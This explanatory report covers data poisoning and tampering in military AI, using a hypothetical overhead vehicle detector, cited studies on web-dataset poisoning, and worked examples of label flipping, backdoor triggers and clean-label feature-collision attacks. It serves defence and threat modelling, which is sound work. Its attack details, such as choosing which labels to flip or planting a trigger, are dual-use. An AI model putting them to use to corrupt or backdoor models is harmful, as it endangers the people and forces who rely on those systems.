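# Protecting the training data of military AI from poisoning and tampering through repeated testing

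## How military AI systems get their data and what an attacker could gain

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. A developer uses a procedure that fits an adjustable program to a large set of training data, and the result is a *model*. Armed forces want models to recognise targets, advise commanders and steer uncrewed vehicles. Because the data largely determine what a model does, anyone who can change the data can change the model's behaviour without touching its software. Protecting training data means making tampering difficult, finding the changes that get through, and limiting the harm they can do.

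GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by the audit office of the US Congress, uses two programs to show how AI differs from ordinary software. One turns the text of a late invoice red every time because a person wrote that instruction. The other learns to recognise submarines in a video feed from examples instead of a written description. Staff gather many images of submarines, label them, and check the model's answers while it trains.

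The Pentagon's first inventory of its AI work, from April 2021, listed 685 projects, 88 per cent of them funded from research and development budgets. One of the few already in operation was Project Maven, which finds objects of interest in drone video. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven's targeting platform now combines drone feeds with satellite imagery, radar and signals intelligence, and that the Pentagon had made it an official programme of record.

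### One detector, from camera to battlefield

In this hypothetical example, an army wants software that finds military vehicles in overhead images. The figures are invented, but the stages follow the life cycle in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from ETSI, a European standards body.

The army starts with images its own drones and satellites have recorded. These cover its training grounds well but the opponent's territory badly, so it buys more from a commercial satellite company. Engineers discard the cloudy images, cut the rest into 50,000 square tiles and store them with a cloud provider. A labelling contractor then pays people to draw a box around each vehicle and choose its label from a list that includes truck, tank, civilian car and missile launcher. Trucks and cars are common in the tiles, but only 300 tiles show a launcher.

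The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, invited bids in 2024 for a data-labelling contract named Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date and gave Maven's image-recognition software as an example of what it would support. Enabled Intelligence, then a five-year-old company, won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

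The developers of the detector download a *pretrained model*, which somebody else has trained on millions of ordinary photographs and which already responds to edges, shadows and textures. Adapting it takes far less data than training a model from scratch. However, using it adds a second supply chain, as ETSI points out, and the army may know very little about that supply chain.

After training, the developers test the detector on tiles they held back, and the army puts it on its drones. Its accuracy falls when winter comes or the opponent repaints its vehicles. Engineers call this *drift*, meaning that the incoming data no longer match the data the model learned from. GAO gives the example of a maintenance model that learned from vehicles in the desert and may do badly on vehicles elsewhere. So the army collects images from the field, analysts correct the detector's mistakes, and the developers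 add the corrected tiles to the old ones and train again. The *data supply chain* is all the organisations, systems and steps that data passes through before a model learns from it. Retraining turns the detector's chain into a loop, because the detector's corrected output becomes part of its training data.

### What training does

A model is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It takes a tile's pixel values and produces a score for each name on the list. During training, the procedure runs this calculation on a labelled tile and compares the scores with the label. A formula turns the difference into a single number, the *loss*, which is large when the answer is wrong. The procedure then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts it accordingly. It repeats this for the other tiles, usually going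 through the whole set many times, until the developers judge the accuracy good enough. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly defines training as the stage in which a model learns parameters that minimise its error on the training data.

No step in this loop checks the labels against reality, so training fits false patterns the same way it fits true ones. If most of the 300 launcher tiles come from one desert site, detecting sand lowers the loss about as well as detecting the launcher, and the finished detector may respond partly to sand. If someone has labeled a launcher "truck", training lowers the loss by shifting the detector towards classifying launchers as trucks.

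### The terms of an attack

*Data poisoning* is deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Tampering* is the unauthorised alteration of data, labels or records while they are being stored, moved or processed. An opponent's agent at the labelling contractor who relabels launchers as trucks in the detector's training data is doing both. An intruder who edits the log of who last opened the launcher tiles is tampering but not poisoning. An opponent can also poison without tampering, by parking oddly painted trucks where a commercial satellite will pass and hoping the pictures end up in the training set. The pictures accurately show what was there, so anyone who later checks the files for alterations will find none.

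A *backdoor*, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular *trigger* (a pattern, object, phrase or condition) is present. For the detector, the trigger could be a square of white tarpaulin on a vehicle's roof. The detector would label a launcher as a truck when the square was present and correctly otherwise. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. If such squares were common, users would see the detector mislabel launchers and start asking why.

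A supervisor who opens one of the agent's tiles sees a launcher labeled "truck" and knows something is wrong. A *clean-label poison* avoids this because its label looks correct to a human reviewer. For example, it might be an image of a real truck with a white square on its roof, correctly labeled "truck". Enough of these images may teach the detector to associate the square with "truck". These attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they are also more realistic, since many attackers can get an image into a dataset without controlling how it is labeled.

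The *poison budget* is the number or share of training examples the attacker can control. An agent who handles 250 of the 50,000 tiles has a budget of 0.5 per cent. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If testers add the white square to 50 launcher images that were not used in training, and the model labels 45 of them as trucks, the rate is 90 per cent. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on unmanipulated inputs. Neither measure means much alone. For example, a detector that labels every vehicle a truck would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent without having a backdoor. The dangerous case is a high attack success rate in a model whose clean accuracy still looks normal.

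### What the attacker might want

The crudest aim is to make the detector bad at everything until its users give up on it. The earliest known poisoning attacks were of this type. In 2006 researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 others made a spam filter block legitimate mail by training it on spam filled with words from such mail. An attacker could degrade the detector in a similar way by scrambling labels at random. That may require changing a large share of the data, though, and NIST observes that ordinary performance measures usually expose the attack because accuracy drops so far. Even if the attack is discovered, the delay it causes might be enough for an opponent.

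A more patient attacker would try to cause errors only on chosen targets, such as launchers of one type or vehicles at one base. This would barely change overall accuracy. If launchers make up 300 of 50,000 tiles and the detector misses every one, accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Poisoning can also make the detector label civilian buses as launchers. An official of the Pentagon's former Joint AI Center told GAO that if a model for precision strike fails in a conflict, a civilian could become an unintended target. An opponent might see propaganda value in causing such a strike, which would also waste munitions.

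The third aim is a backdoor, which lets the attacker choose when the detector fails. The detector can pass its tests and work properly through months of exercises, then fail when the attacker puts the white squares on the vehicles. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of data both in training and at the time of use. Controlling data at the time of use is a serious obstacle for somebody attacking a hospital or a bank, but a small one for an army that owns the vehicles in the picture. The disadvantage is that a physical trigger is visible, and an analyst looking at the same image may wonder about it.

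There is little published evidence that anyone has poisoned the training data of a working system. In 2021 ETSI found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had caused substantial real-world harm, but it warned that such attacks are hard to detect, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they haven't happened. The incidents it listed were civilian, including one in which social media users taught a chatbot to post offensive messages within 24 hours and another in which someone flooded a malware-scanning site with doctored samples. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, states more firmly that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and cites 2025 research that put the share of organisations affected at around 25 per cent. That figure depends on victims being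 able to tell poisoned data from data that is merely bad, which is not easy.

### Honest mistakes and deception at the moment of use

In 2021 an Air Force general described a test of an experimental target recogniser, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One. Its first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a second sensor looking for several missiles from nearly overhead. The recogniser was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. The general said, "It's because we fed it the wrong training data."

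That system went wrong without an attack, because training fitted its parameters to examples that were wrong for the job. Poisoning works through the same mechanism, except that an attacker chooses where the model goes wrong, while honest faults fall wherever data collection was weak. The Australian Signals Directorate lists low-quality data as a separate risk, "not an intentional attack". The two can look alike to a development team, so honest errors can hide an attack. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures may well be out of date, but a few extra missed launchers would not stand out in a system performing at anything like that level.

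Faults in data other than training data can cause similar tragedies. In February 2026 an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people. Former officials blamed old, human-curated target data that did not show the school, an error that retraining an image detector would not have corrected.

Poisoning also differs from *evasion*, which means deceiving a finished model through the input it receives. A crew practises evasion when it paints its launcher with a pattern designed to confuse the detector. This does not change the model's parameters or require access to its training data. A backdoor can look similar in the field, because it too can involve putting a mark on a vehicle. Testers can distinguish the two by trying the mark on one detector trained with the poisoned data and another trained without it. The white square defeats the first and should make little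 difference to the second, whereas a good evasion pattern may well work on both.

### What sets defence apart

Civilian developers face most of these problems too, but a company that builds driverless cars can send out more cars to collect more pictures of pedestrians. Pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to come by, so an attacker can corrupt a large share of them by altering only a few. An agent who controls 30 of the detector's tiles can poison 0.06 per cent of the dataset, but if all 30 show launchers, they make up 10 per cent of the detector's launcher examples.

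Labels are scarce as well as images. According to GAO, teaching a model to recognise even a car takes thousands of images, and labelling military images requires people with the right expertise and often a security clearance. Much of the data also sits on unconnected networks with different classification levels. Defense Daily's *Integrating Data Across Classification Levels A Challenge For AI* reports on a paper by Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke of US Special Operations Command, who considered this the biggest obstacle to using AI in the field. They wrote that every step of handling the data "required direct human interaction". Each manual transfer can introduce mistakes, and an attacker could hide a deliberate alteration among them. The shortage of data also leads developers to use bought imagery, models made by others and *synthetic data* (artificially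 generated images), all of which lengthen the supply chain.

The data supply chain is long. For Sequoia, Enabled Intelligence has partnered with BAE Systems, Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), Whiteboard Federal "and others", according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. The work therefore involves several sets of staff and networks, and the customer depends on security it does not run itself. ETSI sees particular risk where one subcontractor handles data for several companies.

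Secrecy keeps outside researchers, who find many of the faults in public datasets, from examining military ones. NGA posted the full Sequoia request only on a classified site, and the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified work, as GAO noted in a companion report whose public version also omits material the Pentagon considered sensitive. The secrecy also keeps attackers from studying the data, but this may offer only limited protection. ETSI cites experiments in which a very small number of poisoned examples made a model misclassify even though the attacker knew nothing about its architecture.

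The last difference is that the opponent controls some of what the images show. An army photographing enemy territory records vehicles that the enemy has painted, covered, moved or built out of plywood. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That is evasion, but the same images may go into the next round of training. A civilian precedent is the software that monitors industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain it on readings from the running plant because the plant's normal behaviour shifts over time. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. The opponent of a vehicle detector could try the same without breaking into anything, just by choosing what to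 leave in the open.

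## Finding the points where data can be corrupted

An opponent can corrupt a detector's training data by parking decoys under a satellite's path. Other entry points include the labelling contractor, the cloud store and the website that supplies the pretrained model. Before choosing defences, a team needs to know where these entry points are and which matter most, an exercise called *threat modelling*. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to make a rough threat model at the design stage and refine it as they build.

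### From a list of suppliers to a ranking

The team begins by listing every source of data and everyone who handles it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to identify their suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors. It also tells them to find out which vendors can access their data and whether any of that data goes offshore. For the detector, the list includes the drone units, the satellite company, the cloud provider, the labelling contractor, the developers of the pretrained model and the analysts who correct field images.

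Software belongs on the list too, because the program that cuts images into tiles can alter all 50,000 of them. In 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, disguised as a component of the machine learning toolkit PyTorch, and stole data from people who installed it. The incident appears in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). Before a workshop, the researchers surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, and 78 per cent said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is small, but people who attend a workshop on this subject probably know their suppliers better than most.

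Next, the team draws a diagram of what passes between everyone on the list. For example, images go out to the labelling contractor and come back with labels, the pretrained model arrives as a file of parameters, and corrected field images return to the training set. The diagram should include copies, such as the one a developer keeps for experiments, because a corrupted copy can be merged back into the main set.

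The team then marks every point where trust changes because data pass to or from people or systems that the army does not control or that follow different security rules. The delivery from the satellite company is one such point. The labelling contractor accounts for two, because the tiles go to the contractor and come back.

The fourth step is to write down who could change the data at each point, whether or not they are supposed to. An administrator at the cloud provider may be able to replace a tile even if they have never opened one. An enemy crew has no login, but it can change what the images show by moving its vehicles.

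Finally, the team asks how easily an opponent could access each point, how much a change there could affect the model, and how likely the army is to notice it. Describing the answers in words works about as well as scoring and multiplying them, because the scores would be guesses. The table shows how the detector's team might rank its five main points, most urgent first.

| Entry point | Who could change data there | Ease of access for an opponent | Effect on launcher detection | Chance that the army notices |
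|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field images for retraining | Enemy crews, analysts | High | Moderate, and repeated at each retraining | Low, because the result looks like drift |
| Labelling contractor | Labellers, supervisors, intruders | Medium | High, since 30 tiles are a tenth of the launcher examples | Medium for wrong labels, low for clean-label poisons |
| Pretrained model | Its developers, anyone who can add to its training data, anyone who uploads a copy | High if it learned from public data | Uncertain after adaptation | Low |
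| Satellite company | Its staff and subcontractors, intruders | Low | High for areas that only the company covers | Low |
| Cloud store | Administrators, anyone with stolen passwords | Low | Very high, since it holds every tile and label | High if the army keeps a separate record to compare, otherwise low |

The cloud store ranks last, even though corrupting it would have the greatest effect, because an opponent would have to break in and the army can easily detect changes. The pretrained model ranks in the middle because the team doesn't know how much hidden behaviour would survive adaptation to overhead images, which is a good reason to run an experiment. The order changes as the army adds defences. If the contractor has two people label every tile independently, an agent would need an accomplice to mislabel launchers, and the contractor may then rank below the pretrained model.

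### Weak points that many attacks share

Researchers have published too many attacks on machine learning for a small team to build a separate defence against each one. The UK's cyber agency faced a similar problem when it wanted simple principles for developers, and it brought in Roke, a British engineering company, to help sort the threats. Roke placed a machine learning specialist with the agency's team, and together they researched where threats might come from and mapped which stage of development each type of attack needs access to. A *red team*, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, then attacked a generic machine learning workflow.

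According to Roke, many attacks that work differently need access to the same weak points, so protecting those points would stop a large range of attacks. For example, an intruder in the detector's training environment could relabel launchers, add white squares to trucks or swap the pretrained model for a doctored one. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), which came out of the exercise, calls the training environment a high-value target because it brings the data together with outside software and pretrained models. It recommends restricting access to people who need it and logging what they change.

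This is useful mainly against attackers who need access to the training environment. Enemy crews who stage a scene for a satellite don't need it, because the army collects the misleading images and adds them to the training data itself. The workflow in the exercise was also generic, so the red team could learn where attacks need access but not how often they would succeed against a particular army's detector. Roke's account is a contractor's description of its own project and gives no success rates. Roke later tried the principles on other work, including software that looks for cancerous growths in CT scans.

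Neither edition of the principles specifically covers *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples, because developers build such systems so differently. A team that trains a drone to manoeuvre this way would have to extend the map, starting by identifying who can alter the simulator or the rules for scoring success.

### Labellers, insiders and image suppliers

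One labeller can do a lot of damage. NCSC advises organisations to vet labellers according to the harm that mislabelling could cause and, where vetting isn't feasible, to split the dataset so that no labeller has access to a large part of it. If the contractor divided the 50,000 tiles at random among 50 people, each would see 1,000 tiles, including about six of the 300 launcher tiles. But few people can recognise a launcher from above, and the contractor may well send the difficult tiles to those who can, so one specialist might handle most of the launcher tiles. Splitting the data therefore protects common objects better than the rare ones the army cares about most.

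The agency also suggests having several people label the same item, flagging disagreements, and auditing labels at random. Suppose an agent has relabelled 30 launchers as trucks, and an auditor checks a random 1,000 of the 50,000 tiles. The sample has about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30 (1 − 0.98³⁰). An auditor who finds one will probably take it for an honest mistake. Checking only the tiles labelled "launcher" would find none of them, because all 30 are now labelled "truck". Even an audit of every tile would miss clean-label poisons, whose labels are correct.

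Insiders other than labellers can also corrupt the data. A developer can change which tiles go into training, and an analyst can make wrong corrections to field images. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which US agencies wrote with counterparts in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, tells organisations to secure data against insiders as well as network intruders from the moment the data arrive.

It is harder for the army to check what happened before the data arrived, because it often has nothing of its own to compare the satellite images with. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that checksums and signatures show only that a file matches its source, and do not cover changes the supplier made before publishing it. A second company's image of the same place on the same day would help to expose an alteration made inside the first company, but not a decoy, since both satellites would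 photograph it.

The directorate also advises customers to write security requirements into contracts and agree who is responsible for what. A contract can give the army the right to inspect a labelling contractor's records, but the army can't use it to identify a labeller who works for the opponent. When a source remains doubtful, NCSC prefers that developers use less data, or synthetic data, rather than untrusted data. However, the detector's training set has hardly any launcher tiles to spare. NCSC treats tools that search for poisoned examples as a last resort, because researchers have tested them mainly in academic settings.

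### Web datasets that change after someone checks them

Developers of pretrained models often use datasets of hundreds of millions of images from the web. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could add examples to such a dataset and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could actually add them.

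They found that he could, because many of these datasets contain no images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone training on it has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the curators collected the addresses. By then some site owners have let their domain names expire, and whoever buys a name decides which picture the address returns. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, since the later user receives a different picture from the one the curators saw. The attacker cannot change the captions, so he looks for addresses whose captions already suit him.

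At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. For $1,000, he could have controlled at least 0.01 to 0.61 per cent of a dataset, depending on the dataset (the researchers' summary gives a slightly higher range, 0.02 to 0.79 per cent). Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even COYO-700M, another index of images, had 0.1 per cent of its images on purchasable domains the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

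To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message each time instead of an image. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted image as intended 60 per cent of the time.

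In the second attack, *frontrunning*, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied for use as training data. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site took twice a month. The snapshot software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate to the minute when it would reach a given page. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the false version even after they repaired the live page. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

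Much of this is now out of date. The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study, and six added integrity checks based on hashes (short codes that change when a file changes). They also supplied a fix for the most popular download tool and told Wikipedia about the timing problem. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes for their images. In 2025 the NSA still described both attacks as viable threats and advised collectors to randomise the order of snapshots, or to hold edits back until someone has reviewed them. The prices and percentages are from 2022 and 2023 and should not be read as current.

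Wikipedia is also a small part of what language models learn from. It accounts for 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, so poisoning 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would affect only about 0.004 per cent of the dataset's documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how the rest of the web could be poisoned through the comment sections under articles and blog posts. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced real comments with test messages in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the steps that developers use to prepare training data. About 71.9 per cent of the messages survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for language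 and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent that a message aimed at a random page reaches the training set.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed for a backdoor in one experiment, would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could do. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments, and some sites require an account or delete spam. Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's whole share, but an attacker would have to target every page in the archive to reach it.

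The same analysis ruled out advertisements as a suspected entry point. They also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but the crawler does not save their text, so poison in an advertisement never reaches the model. A team mapping its own chain can likewise follow a test example through every step before spending money on a defence.

### Language models from commercial suppliers

A defence ministry that adopts a commercial language model depends on all these upstream sources and usually cannot inspect them. Plexal and GCSCC observe that outside services hide their underlying layers, including a model's training data and how its owner updates it. In their survey, 28 per cent of participants said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. A ministry may not even have chosen the model, since suppliers can add AI features to systems already in use. The Australian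 Signals Directorate advises organisations to ask about such features.

NSA recommends asking a model's developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate provides limited assurance, because a developer who failed to notice poisoned data could still truthfully sign it. Users who download a model from a public website also need to confirm that it is the right model. NCSC mentions researchers who altered a language model to give false answers and uploaded it to a public hub, disguised as a clean version of a popular model.

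Further training by the ministry or its supplier may weaken what the model learned earlier. Graf and colleagues poisoned small language models to favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained them on clean examples of helpful and safe answers. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. This trend may not continue in commercial models, which are far larger. It also may not hold for a backdoor, which ordinary clean examples might never activate.

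### Public evidence of real attacks

The Australian Signals Directorate states that adversaries already poison training data, citing joint reporting on AI data security that appears to be the guidance it wrote with the NSA. But that guidance's discussion of web datasets describes what attackers could do and cites the 2023 experiments, without identifying an actual attack. Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks by searching for domains that had changed both owners and images. In one dataset of 3 million images, they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found none that looked malicious, though they could check only a sample.

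*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases as real-world poisoning. Only two involve outsiders manipulating information that real systems might use: Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be offensive, and the Pravda network. The third is a study of how altered data could mislead software that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth, "Wikipedia and LAION attacks (2023)", appears to refer to research by Carlini and colleagues, who deliberately avoided poisoning anything outside their own computers.

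Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network as a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. He writes that this content may enter the training data of language models, or reach users through *retrieval*, in which a chatbot looks up documents while composing an answer. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have just found it online, in which case blocking the site would solve the problem, even if the training data was never poisoned. To demonstrate poisoning, an investigator would have to find the network's articles in a model's training data and show that a model trained without them answers differently. Commercial developers rarely release the data needed for this.

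The network's approach is plausible. Developers increasingly use software to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of odd strings or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning. Propaganda that reads like ordinary prose may therefore survive rewriting better than cruder attacks.

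The reported near-boarding of a Chinese vessel after an AI-supported error is even weaker evidence, because nothing public links the error to poisoned data. Like the Minab strike, it may not have involved an attacker. Accidental faults are difficult to tell from attacks, which could matter a great deal in a crisis, when a government may have to decide within hours whether an opponent caused a failure. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and attribution, a question that research on military AI has largely neglected.

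None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a fielded military model. Hershkovitz was writing about national security and would have had good reason to lead with such a case, so its absence from his four suggests that none is public. It is weaker evidence that none has happened, because an army that had poisoned an opponent's model would want to keep using the backdoor, and an army that discovered one might not want to admit it. There is interest in such attacks. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, argues for covertly poisoning the data of adversaries' military AI within the law of armed conflict.

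### Whether closed data keep attackers out

Military data are arguably hard to reach. The attacks on web datasets worked because the web is open. Carlini and colleagues needed a published index to know which domains to buy and a published schedule to time an edit, and an army publishes neither. Anyone who wants to alter its tiles needs an agent, a break-in or many plywood decoys. Access to upstream data also doesn't guarantee an effect. The buyer of 41,000 web photographs would still have to make them cause a detector to miss a launcher seen from above, even after developers have adapted the model with tiles he has never seen.

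Hershkovitz argues that corrupting training data is often easier than a conventional cyber operation, because an attacker may not have to breach a classified system if he can leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. The attacker plants the material once, but everyone who uses it has to search for the corruption. On this view, keeping the finished system secret does little good when its training data comes from public websites.

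Which view is right depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from public sources. A vehicle detector learns to recognise a launcher mostly from the army's 300 tiles, so keeping its data closed protects it fairly well against strangers on the internet, but much less against labellers and enemy crews, who can reach those tiles. A commercial language model that summarises reports for a headquarters got nearly all its training before the headquarters received it, and keeping the headquarters' own files secret does not remove any corrupted data from that earlier training.

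An army can make both kinds of attack harder, though it can't realistically rule them out. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) advises the Pentagon to do this by using robust models, preparing input data better and combining data from several sources. For example, if the detector's team compares camera images with radar before adding them to the training set, a plywood launcher that looks real on camera must also look like metal on radar.

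## How corrupted data changes a trained model

A labeller who works for the opponent may be able to change 30 of the detector's 300 launcher tiles, but he doesn't control the training. He alters some examples, and the developers then fit the model to whatever data they have. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write this as a problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation:

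> Attacker: choose P, with |P| ≤ b, to maximise G(θ(P))
>
> Training: θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the set of clean training examples, P is the set of poisoned ones, and D ∪ P is the two together. |P| is the number of poisoned examples, and b is the poison budget. θ stands for all the model's parameters, and L is the loss on the training data. The second line describes ordinary training, and θ(P) is the set of parameters it produces when the attacker chooses P. G measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the originals drop out of D and the altered versions go into P.

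G depends on the attacker's aim. If he wants to ruin the detector, G is its error rate on all clean tiles. If he wants to hide launchers, G is its error rate on launcher tiles. If he wants to plant a backdoor, G is the share of launchers with a white square that the detector labels as trucks, and its accuracy on clean tiles must stay normal.

The problem is very hard to solve exactly, because the attacker would have to retrain the model for every P he considers. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 30 launcher tiles out of 300. Many attackers therefore train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the real one. According to Cinà and colleagues, it often does. An opponent with photographs of his own launchers could build such a substitute without seeing the army's tiles.

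These shortcuts make published success rates hard to interpret. A better optimiser might do more damage with the same budget, but researchers often assume the attacker knows more about the model than a real opponent would.

### A boundary moved by three labels

A much simpler detector could measure a vehicle's length and label it a launcher if it is longer than a set boundary. The boundary is the only parameter, and the loss is the number of training tiles that the detector gets wrong. The training set has ten trucks, two each of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 metres. It also has ten launchers: two of 11 metres, three of 12, two of 14, two of 15 and one of 16. A boundary of 10.5 metres separates the trucks from the launchers without error.

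An attacker who can change three labels can relabel either the three 12-metre launchers or the three longest launchers as trucks. The table gives the loss in each case at four possible boundaries. No boundary outside the table gives a lower loss than the best one in each column.

| Boundary | Loss with correct labels | Loss with the 12-metre launchers relabelled | Loss with the three longest launchers relabelled |
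|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 m | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 11.5 m | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 m | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 14.5 m | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Relabelling the three 12-metre launchers as trucks moves the boundary from 10.5 to 13 metres. The detector then labels all five launchers shorter than 13 metres as trucks, so the attacker hides five launchers by changing three labels. Only the two 11-metre launchers count as errors, because they still have their correct labels. If the attacker relabels the three longest launchers instead, the boundary stays at 10.5 metres and he gains nothing.

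In real attacks too, the damage depends on which labels are flipped. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful ones, but that finding the most harmful ones is computationally intractable, so attackers approximate. A neural network has millions of parameters and a much more complicated decision boundary, but wrong labels can shift that boundary in the same way. A large network may also memorise a few mislabelled tiles without changing how it classifies similar vehicles, which makes the damage harder to predict.

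The example also shows why the people who label the training tiles shouldn't label the test tiles. On twenty correctly labelled vehicles of the same lengths, the poisoned detector would score 75 per cent. If the same labeller had also relabelled the 12-metre launchers in the test set, the developers would measure 90 per cent.

### How a backdoor forms

Flipped labels make the detector consistently miss certain launchers. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead trains the detector to falsely associate a trigger with a label. Suppose the detector adds up points for features in a tile, then labels the vehicle a launcher if the total is positive and a truck if it is negative. A launcher's shape adds 4 points, and a white square on the roof adds none because no training tile has included one.

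The attacker now adds images of launchers with white squares, labelled "truck". Training can fit these images by making the square contribute, say, −6. A launcher with a square then scores −2 and is classified as a truck, while a launcher without one still scores +4. Reducing the points for a launcher's shape would lower the loss less, because the detector would then get hundreds of ordinary launchers wrong.

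On this account, clean data can help a model learn to respond to the square. Without ordinary launchers in the training set, the model could fit the poisoned tiles by treating a launcher's shape as the sign of a truck, and the square would barely matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The training set contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in the corner and labelled 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training, a patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network answer 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

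Backdoors of this type go back to BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017). According to Cinà and colleagues, BadNets was the first work to consider a customer who hands all of the training to an outside company. That company, or someone who intercepts the exchange, returns a model that responds to a small patch, and the customer accepts it after checking only its accuracy. Later researchers tried patterns blended across the whole image and natural-looking changes, such as sunglasses on a face. A military counterpart to the sunglasses might be an unusual camouflage net, which would attract less attention than a white square.

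### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, partly because of how training works. If the attacker puts white squares on real trucks, the detector can already recognise the trucks by their shape, so using the square reduces the loss only slightly.

Poison Frogs (Shafahi et al., 2018) describes an attack that needs no trigger. It exploits how developers adapt pretrained models. The pretrained part turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and similar objects usually get similar lists. Developers often leave this part unchanged and train only a final layer, which learns which features go with which label. To make the model label a particular launcher image as a truck, an attacker faintly alters a picture of a truck until its features nearly match the launcher's, which researchers call a *feature collision*. The altered picture still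 looks like a truck to a reviewer, so its label seems correct. By training on it, the final layer learns to label any image with those features as a truck, including the chosen launcher image.

The attacker needs the launcher image in advance. Cinà and colleagues note that attacks designed for particular test images are not expected to work on other images, even of the same type of object. This seriously limits such attacks against a drone, which may photograph a launcher from any angle and in any light.

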